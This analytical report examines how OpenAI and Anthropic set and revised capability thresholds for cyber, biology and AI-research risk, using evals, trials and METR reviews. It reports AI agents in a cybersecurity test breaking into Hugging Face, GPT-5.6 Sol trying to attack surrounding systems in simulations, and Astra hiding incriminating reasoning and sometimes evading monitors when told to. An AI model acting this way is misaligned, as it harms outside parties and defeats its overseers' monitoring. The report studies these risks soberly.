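A model with High ability should pass all three tests, so failing any of them rules High out. Passing all three does not prove High ability, because the tests leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. For instance, the emulated networks had no defenders who might notice the intruder, and they had less clutter than a real network. OpenAI calls strong results "necessary but not sufficient". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI treated it as High because the tests could no longer rule that out.

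This is the main reason developers declared most crossings under the cannot-rule-out standard. Most biology tests work the same way, and nobody should run the experiment that would settle the question, in which novices try to make a weapon with a model's help. A developer that has already built its safeguards also gives up little by declaring a crossing it cannot prove.

Under this standard, when safeguards become mandatory depends as much on the tests as on the written definition. A developer that keeps writing harder tests can rule out High for longer than one with easy tests. The standard therefore requires safeguards somewhere below the real threshold, but nobody knows how far below.

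GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the capture-the-flag challenges and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Its clear gain was on the emulated networks, where it completed 80% of the scenarios, up from 53%. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. If that judgment rested on CVE-Bench, three percentage points separated a model that needed High safeguards from one that did not. Irregular, a security lab that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor at simulated network attacks but slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It solved none of Irregular's long, multi-stage scenarios.

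The evidence supports only a cautious rating. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless wrote on X that this was the first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI had spent months on the safeguards, and they were running at launch. It trained the model to hold back on harmful requests, monitored conversations, and sent some risky traffic to a less capable model. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity. Other logged-in users kept those functions by default, so reaching the threshold mostly led to closer monitoring, with little loss of access.

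### Astra, August and September 2026

Six months later OpenAI reached its highest cyber threshold, and this time it was not ready.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI afterwards pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter controls |
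| 18 August | Many Astra workloads are still on hold, and so is OpenAI's largest planned training run |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra and limits access to its strongest cyber functions |

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a high-level goal. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the morning after it concluded, based on tests from the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical capability.

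By 1 September, OpenAI no longer needed the cannot-rule-out standard, because *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a direct demonstration of the model's cyber capabilities. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that it remembered some of the flaws from training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system in a lab, and were told not to give it any ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in both. It took 29 hours to break out of a copy of the browser that lacked some of the public release's protections, and 12 more to defeat the official version. It needed less than 12 hours for the operating system.

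Cybersecurity, unlike biology, allows this kind of proof because a lab can carry out the dangerous act itself without hurting anyone. Even so, OpenAI had to exercise judgment. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not see it succeed against any fully hardened target. The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened" systems, so OpenAI could have used this result to argue that Astra was below the threshold. It did not, which counts against the idea that developers always read their own thresholds in their favor.

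### What the Critical rating changed

The threshold was only one of two things that slowed OpenAI that summer. The company linked its two-week training pause mainly to the Hugging Face break-in. The threshold began to affect its work on 7 August, when OpenAI stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and extended monitoring to all Astra runs that used tools. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

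OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring, part of which predates the rating, used computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had asked whether AI companies would slow down when money was at stake. OpenAI did slow down for a time, but the length of the delay is uncertain. The release came only 27 days after the first announcement, and nobody outside the company knows what date it had planned.

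The threshold also limited what customers got. OpenAI at first restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it later to defenders through its Daybreak Blue access program. Everyone else received a version with heavier checks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these checks could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security. Under the High threshold in February, OpenAI had left the riskier functions open by default, so the Critical threshold constrained it considerably more.

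It is less clear how ready the safeguards were on 3 September. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving harmful cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI backed the model up with further filters. Monitoring is another safeguard, and it relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI found that Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

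In one such test, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack. The UK's AI Security Institute also concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it escape monitoring. It did not test whether Astra would escape monitoring, and it could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. OpenAI therefore released its first Critical model with known weaknesses in one safeguard, before outside testing of that safeguard was finished.

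### Did the Critical threshold trigger in time?

Critical, unlike High, requires safeguards during development, so it should trigger before a model becomes dangerous inside the company. OpenAI learned of Astra's ability by testing a model it had already trained, which is a risk with any threshold that depends on tests. Three weeks later, it restarted a large paused training run under the new rules. OpenAI had known that it might need these safeguards since it published its first framework in December 2023, more than two and a half years earlier.

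The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence that the threshold came late. Agents running a cybersecurity test compromised another company's systems. Astra was not one of the models involved. According to Fortune (2026), they included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. OpenAI had rated Sol High, which is below Critical. A model below the threshold had therefore already been involved in a smaller version of the harm that Critical is meant to prevent, in which a model attacks real systems from inside a lab.

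In OpenAI's defense, the incident may be better evidence of what High required than of where Critical sat. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but the agents were working in a research environment without them. OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not cover every training run and test that used tools, and the company did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI later ran a simulation of the same kind of test, in which Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

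The threshold forced a stop, but much of the preparation that kept the stop short was a response to the accidental Hugging Face break-in, which no threshold had prevented. OpenAI had begun to isolate its research systems and widen its monitoring before it reached any conclusion about Astra. Without the break-in, it would have had weaker controls and more work left to do at the time of the 7 August finding.

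OpenAI went from its first High rating in cybersecurity to "cannot rule out Critical" in six months. In biology, more than a year has passed since the first High rating, and no model has crossed a higher threshold. The gap between two levels can therefore give much less warning in one field than in another.

OpenAI has since begun requiring the new monitoring for tool-use tests and reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, which took part in the break-in. Some of the safeguards that its framework had reserved for Critical models during development now start at Sol's level of capability.

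## Did the AI research threshold move as models approached it?

Anthropic hardly changed the wording of its main biology threshold while its models improved, but it changed its AI research threshold four times. It introduced that threshold in October 2024 and revised it in March 2025 and in February, April and July 2026. In November 2026, the company declared that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic considers AI research the ability with the widest consequences. If models help build better models faster, every other threat on Anthropic's list could develop very quickly, and any threshold would give less warning. The definition of the AI research threshold has changed often, so it is the obvious one to examine for critics who think developers place thresholds just beyond their newest models.

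### The threshold in each edition of the policy

| Edition | Definition | Anthropic's leading model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A 50% success rate on a set of autonomy tasks | Claude 2 |
| October 2024 | Automating entry-level AI research, or dramatically speeding up progress | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| March 2025 | Lower level: "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". Upper level: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
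| February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due to AI, or models that could replace all its researchers | Claude Mythos 5 |

The 2023 test was about a different ability, autonomous replication. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded that ability to a checkpoint and added a separate threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. The move from a 50% score to an automated researcher was therefore more a change in the ability being tested than a higher bar. The new threshold is harder to verify, though, because anyone with the tasks can check a 50% success rate, while people can argue for a long time about whether a model does a junior employee's whole job.

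In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels with different requirements, listed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). A model at the lower level needed ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. A model at the upper level needed a similar case and at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop states from stealing the model's weights.

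Under that edition, Anthropic also considered both levels ruled out for any model that could not yet do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. This shortcut worked only while models failed the tasks. According to a thread by Hjalmar Wijk of METR, quoted in *wunan's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 described all of Anthropic's AI research tests as close to saturation. Wijk thought the card contained very little evidence to rule out an imminent, dramatic acceleration.

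Three months later, in February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the lower level. The only remaining threshold for AI research was the point at which a model could fit two years of progress into one. This was roughly the same as the upper level in the 2025 policy, which an appendix defined as a year's growth in effective compute, observed or projected, equal to two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic conceded in Version 3.0 that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have lighter requirements, but it did not add any.

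### How the current test works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out two ways to meet the threshold. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model does not seem close to this.

The other way is for progress to accelerate, and Anthropic has to work through four steps to decide whether it has:

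1. **The baseline.** Anthropic takes the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations under those conditions. Progress has to be double both, so the higher figure decides.
2. **The current rate.** Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling in the overall abilities of its models. A forecast is enough.
3. **The share due to AI.** It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
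4. **The trend.** If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The choice of baseline can determine whether the threshold is met. Suppose models gained 10 points a year on some index in an ordinary period and 13 points a year during the best three generations. A current pace of 22 points a year would be more than double the ordinary pace but less than double the best one, so Anthropic would not have met the threshold. The attribution step is more lenient because "plausible" is a low standard of proof.

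In July, Anthropic added a clarification to the trend step. If AI dramatically sped up progress but other factors, such as a chip shortage, slowed it by just as much, the overall pace would stay constant and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and that a constant pace is no sign of this. AI could therefore do most of a company's research without meeting the threshold, provided the company's overall progress was not speeding up.

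It is hard to say whether these edits raised the threshold overall. The fastest sustained pace is a stricter baseline than an average, and the trend step adds a requirement. But the 2025 appendix put average growth in effective compute at about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one year meant roughly a thousandfold increase. The July text illustrates a doubling with a rise from ninefold to 81-fold, which is a much smaller increase, though only an example.

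### Twice the progress takes far more than twice the productivity

Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. The ninefold annual growth in its example is a threefold gain in training compute multiplied by a threefold gain from better algorithms. Doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year. If training compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

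Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, extends the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), estimating that algorithmic progress would have to run two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Speeding up researchers does not speed up progress proportionally, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiment compute matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. With the same compute, a company would need four times the labor to go twice as fast and nine times the labor to go three times as fast.

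Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a company that has been moving fast for months has used up more of them. Cotra says this figure is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labor and compute matter equally.

By the same model, if researchers became twice as productive and nothing else changed, algorithmic progress would run about 1.4 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow about 14-fold in a year instead of ninefold, which is only about 1.2 times the old pace. The power users in the Opus 4.5 system card reported a median twofold gain from using Opus 4.5, so even if their estimates were accurate, they were far from the threshold.

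A threshold based on productivity would have triggered much earlier. Anthropic's choice to use the pace of progress is still reasonable, since that pace determines how soon the next dangerous ability arrives. But by the time the threshold is met, AI has already changed the company's research a great deal.

### The August report and the figure of 1.97

METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's reasoning in May, in a review of the company's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any weaker model automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had emerged since the report. It found the report's own evidence, which included a small staff survey, inadequate. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could speed up before full automation. This was a serious gap because the threshold Anthropic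 had just adopted was about speed.

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, quoted by Zinner, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where the company was less sure. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

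METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". This seems right, since nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The public wording was accurate but gave a false impression of distance from the threshold.

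METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold at the time. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

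How much this disagreement matters depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy's cannot-rule-out standard, a private admission that a doubling "seems plausible" would probably have triggered the safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it has been, so in August the same evidence left the company free to wait.

### METR's October assessment

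METR also published a broader study that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks with the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the numbers. METR judged, though not unanimously, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

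The study did not simply apply Anthropic's test, but its findings bear on each step:

| Step | METR's evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Progress from March 2024 to October 2025 | Anthropic may have been unusually slow in this period |
| Current rate | 1.9 times the baseline on a combined benchmark index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 |
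| Share due to AI | Perhaps 80% of the current acceleration | METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain |
| Trend | No observed bottleneck that would stop further acceleration | Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny explains that either Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. If the earlier scores were understated, that would weaken the case for a doubling, since a higher starting point makes the later rise smaller.

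METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models the company never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. The recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who tracked only product launches would have had good reason to think Anthropic was below the threshold.

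METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had since become the main cause. In staff polls taken through emoji reactions on Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's estimate of the labor speed-up needed to double progress. This fits METR's view, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

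Cotra concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a fair reading of the central estimates, but it can be disputed. The baseline may not be the fastest sustained pace that the policy calls for, and METR restricted its finding to well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall abilities. The restriction was easy to miss in press coverage. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the claim that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

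Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The company said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, Brinsa reports. The concern about rivals is serious, since publishing methods for faster progress would make the danger worse. But the redactions also mean that the public learns least about this threshold when a company gets close to it.

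### The November determination

Anthropic announced its decision in the paperwork for selling its shares to the public, and Zinner compared the successive versions:

| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and had not designated any current model as over the threshold |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
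| 9 November | In a separate system card: Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | It has met the threshold on the basis of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the determination is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The word "expect" in the July test allowed the company to make that determination before it had a model that qualified.

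A threshold should trigger on a forecast if it is to trigger in time. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will always be late. A forecast is less certain but gives more warning. Here the extra warning was modest. By 10 November, nearly four months had passed since the date on which METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and METR's central estimate of the current pace was already about two.

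Forecasts also have a drawback, because outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The material it redacted from METR's study included predictions of how future models would score. An early warning that outsiders cannot check is still better than a late one, but if the company had decided against a warning, outsiders would have found that decision just as hard to challenge.

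### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two developers define the same risk differently. OpenAI's definitions come from the framework it revised in April 2025, which calls the category AI self-improvement.

| Developer | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, since July 2026 | None | Models could replace all its researchers, or progress doubles because of AI |
| OpenAI | Help equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
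| Google DeepMind | AI has sped up AI development substantially beyond historical rates | A model can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

A company moving at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic would meet Anthropic's threshold and arguably Google's lower level, though Google attaches no number to "substantially". It would fall far short of OpenAI's upper level, Critical, which requires progress five times as fast. OpenAI's lower level, High, concerns the quality of the help that researchers get, so a company could reach it long before its overall progress doubled. High is the current threshold most similar to the entry-level researcher threshold that Anthropic dropped.

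Google put Gemini 2.5 Pro below all of its levels in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex below High, its lower level, for self-improvement, while treating it as High in cybersecurity. Both judgments predate METR's October assessment, which covered only Anthropic in depth, so they cannot show whether the two companies have since sped up in the same way.

### Did the definition move away from the models?

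The case that Anthropic moved its threshold as models approached it is strongest for the lower level. By November 2025, its models were close to saturating its AI research tests, so it was becoming harder to rule out that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic deleted that threshold in February 2026. This is what one would expect from a developer that removes a threshold just before its models reach it, and the published record contains no finding that any model had crossed it.

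Anthropic's stated reasons for the February rewrite were mainly about competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, so it no longer wanted to promise safeguards regardless of what its rivals did. It also said it could not yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which protections would then be needed. These reasons explain why Anthropic loosened the requirements for models that cross a threshold, but not why it removed the lower level, which it could have kept with lighter requirements.

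However, the deletion probably reduced safety less than it first appears to. The lower level required two things. Anthropic had already introduced the first, ASL-3 security, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The second, a case about misaligned goals, has a rough successor in a separate threshold for AI systems with access to sensitive assets, under which Anthropic reports on its monitoring and its models' tendencies.

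The charge that the threshold moved as models approached it does not fit the upper level well. Anthropic has kept that level's basic idea, a doubled pace, since 2025. Later editions defined it in more detail, and some of the changes, such as the stricter baseline, made the threshold harder to meet. But four months after the last revision, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on a forecast, when it could have relied on its own judgment that no current model qualified. A company trying to keep the threshold out of reach would have had little reason to do that.

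The requirements for a model that crosses the threshold did change. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could not have trained or deployed a model at the upper level without at least ASL-4 security. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and regular tests of its models' alignment. It now only recommends security that could hold off most states, as one of its recommendations for the whole industry. Its promise to delay development applies only if it has a clear lead or if all comparable rivals can already make a strong safety case. When it announced that it had met the threshold, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

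## Are developers' thresholds so low that crossing them means little?

Critics make the opposite complaint about other developers' thresholds. They say models cross them immediately, little happens as a result, the models were not dangerous anyway, and so people stop paying attention. The record clearly shows that little happened after models crossed some thresholds. The evidence on whether the models were dangerous is mixed, and there is only slight evidence that people have stopped paying attention.

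### Levels that described existing models

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic placed its newest model, Claude 2, at its current safety level, ASL-2, and thought other companies' best models probably belonged there too. The level below, ASL-1, was for systems such as a chess program or a 2018 language model, so every serious chatbot was already at ASL-2 when the policy took effect.

Reaching ASL-2 changed little. It required Anthropic to publish a description of each significant new model, have an acceptable use policy, provide a way to report dangerous outputs, train its models to refuse harmful requests, and detect misuse automatically. Anthropic had already promised many of these measures, some of them to the White House that July, and wrote that its new commitments "do not alter current uses of Claude". The clearest addition was a promise to test future models for signs of ASL-3.

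That promise led to the tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly crossed the threshold. ASL-2 was a baseline, and Anthropic expected the real constraints to come with ASL-3, perhaps within a year or two. They came after 20 months. It is fair to say that ASL-2 changed almost nothing, but Anthropic had not claimed it would do more.

OpenAI's former Medium level is a less clear case, because models took eight to fourteen months to reach it in the four categories. They reached it first in persuasion, in August 2024, where the bar was low: a model only had to be about as convincing as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. Medium in cybersecurity was harder to reach, because OpenAI defined it as a large gain in attackers' productivity, such as halving the time a key task takes.

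Reaching OpenAI's Medium capability level did not block any release. In April 2025, OpenAI deleted the Low and Medium levels, explaining in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that they "were not operationally involved" in its work.

OpenAI's explanation is the strongest support for the claim that thresholds are too low, because it comes from the company that set the level. But Medium had given outsiders a useful warning. OpenAI first rated a model Medium in CBRN ten months before it rated one High in biology, and in cybersecurity the gap was twelve months. Now that Medium is gone, OpenAI's ratings show only whether a model has reached High, so outsiders depend on the company's forecasts to know when one is close.

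### The spread of the High label

The High rating for biology was newsworthy when OpenAI first applied it in July 2025. By September 2026, the company had given it to at least six models.

| Date | Model | Position in OpenAI's range | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Agent for long tasks | High | Below High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning version | Flagship | High | Below High |
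| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagship | High | High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Lower-cost model | High | High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Fastest and cheapest | High | High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Flagship | High | Critical |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the three ratings from July 2026. A year after the first High rating, even the cheapest model in the family was also rated High, so the label no longer distinguished the strongest model from the weakest.

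The label spread partly because OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, which makes new models very unlikely to fall back below the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy, by contrast, allowed a model to return to ASL-2 if defenses against the threat improved or if the dangerous information became widely available, as long as rivals' models were not the cause.

OpenAI's framework also reduces what later crossings require. The framework applies to a new release only if the model might reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. OpenAI expected that most releases might need few new safeguards. After the first crossing, then, a High rating in biology mostly means that existing protections apply to one more model.

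A rating that covers every model is still useful because it determines which protections each one needs, though it can't help compare them. Without it, Luna might have been released with weaker filters because it was cheap. In cybersecurity, OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards with each launch since the first High rating in February 2026. For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity. The models were also getting better at hacking, so the rating may not be the reason for the stronger safeguards.

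### A promise to keep existing protections

Anthropic's current policy requires even fewer new safeguards when another model crosses its lower biology threshold. The company promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, with filters at least as robust as the first version it used. It already does this, so it does not have to add anything.

At the higher biology threshold, for novel weapons, Anthropic would also build on the same protections, applying safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It would look for the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on how to detect them early. It recommends much more for the industry at that threshold, including protections that even well-funded and well-staffed teams would be unlikely to get around. The gap between the two is a good measure of how far Anthropic's own requirements have fallen below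 what it thinks the danger calls for.

A promise to keep a safeguard can still bind a company that has reasons to drop it. In May 2025, Anthropic reserved the right to relax its filters. The filters are costly, and evidence has since appeared that the company could have used to argue for relaxing them.

### Did the biology crossings mark real danger?

The best evidence on how much models could help novices in the summer of 2025 comes from a laboratory trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on lab experience, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.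 The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing the virus.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. They included Claude Opus 4, the first model to get ASL-3 protections, and GPT-5 from 7 August. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

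| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Same task, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference on the core sequence could easily have been due to chance. Only the cell-growing result among regular attenders was statistically significant. People with AI access also finished that task about six days sooner, and they got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

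Anthropic had treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as a sign of acceptable risk in its planning trial for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even the top of the laboratory trial's range is lower. The comparison is rough, because the first trial scored written plans and the second counted finished lab work, but it suggests that the models Anthropic and OpenAI were treating as over their thresholds gave novices modest practical help.

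The trial was too small to show much more than that. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

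Other limits of the trial affect the result in different directions:

- Participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which would be a serious obstacle for an attacker. The tasks were separate, and some were simpler than the real thing. A real attempt would be harder, with or without AI.
- Participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not use the models outside sessions. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to look at. A more determined or practiced user might have got more help.
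- Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

Results from computer-based tests are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. On three of the four sets also given to experts, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

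The two studies are compatible, because answering questions about an experiment is only part of carrying it out. The laboratory result matters more for a threshold about making and using a weapon. But many of the tests developers use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold are on-screen, which helps explain why models crossed the biology thresholds before anyone had shown that the models were dangerous.

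### Did the trial go out of date?

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This suggests that novices' lack of tacit knowledge, a common explanation for the laboratory result, is not the whole explanation, and that better advice might help them. The analysis also found that the accuracy of advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. The analysis did not test new novices in a laboratory, so how much more they would now achieve is unknown.

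SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also doubt that inexperience offers much protection, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic lab skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI, far more than the researchers expected. But if novices can learn a skill without a model, the model adds less to the danger at that step.

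Cases of actual misuse do not settle the question either. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five worrying cases of biology research done with Claude, which Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, attributes to scientists. These cases suggest that watching for dangerous biology requests is worthwhile, but they provide little evidence about the lower threshold, which concerns people with only basic training.

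The evidence suggests that the biology thresholds took effect before models had the capability in question, as the cannot-rule-out standard intends. Whether that was too early depends on how long before. If the errors that held novices back in 2025 were largely gone by 2026, the gap may have been about a year, which is not excessive when a developer needs months to build filters and fix their faults.

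### What a low threshold costs

Filters meant to stop weapon makers can also block legitimate biologists and chemists, and applying the High label to cheap models extends these restrictions to more people. Exempting vetted researchers reduces this burden, but someone has to review their requests.

Safeguards take more staff time than they may seem to. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says engineers had to build the ASL-3 filters into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and worked with the partner companies that also offer Claude. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky also worries that the focus on preventing theft of model weights drew effort away from ordinary security work that would have protected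 the company against more kinds of attack.

Frequent testing has a similar drawback. Anthropic's first policy called for a full assessment every three months, even without a large increase in computing power. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

There is much less evidence that people learn to ignore the warnings, although there is a hint of it in press coverage. When OpenAI first rated a model High in biology, in 2025, the headlines were about bioterrorism. Fourteen months later, the technology site Notebookcheck reported that Astra's biology rating "thankfully" remained at High, because it had not reached Critical. This is only one article, and High was good news compared with Critical, but critics of low thresholds predict this kind of shift from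 alarm to relief at the same rating.

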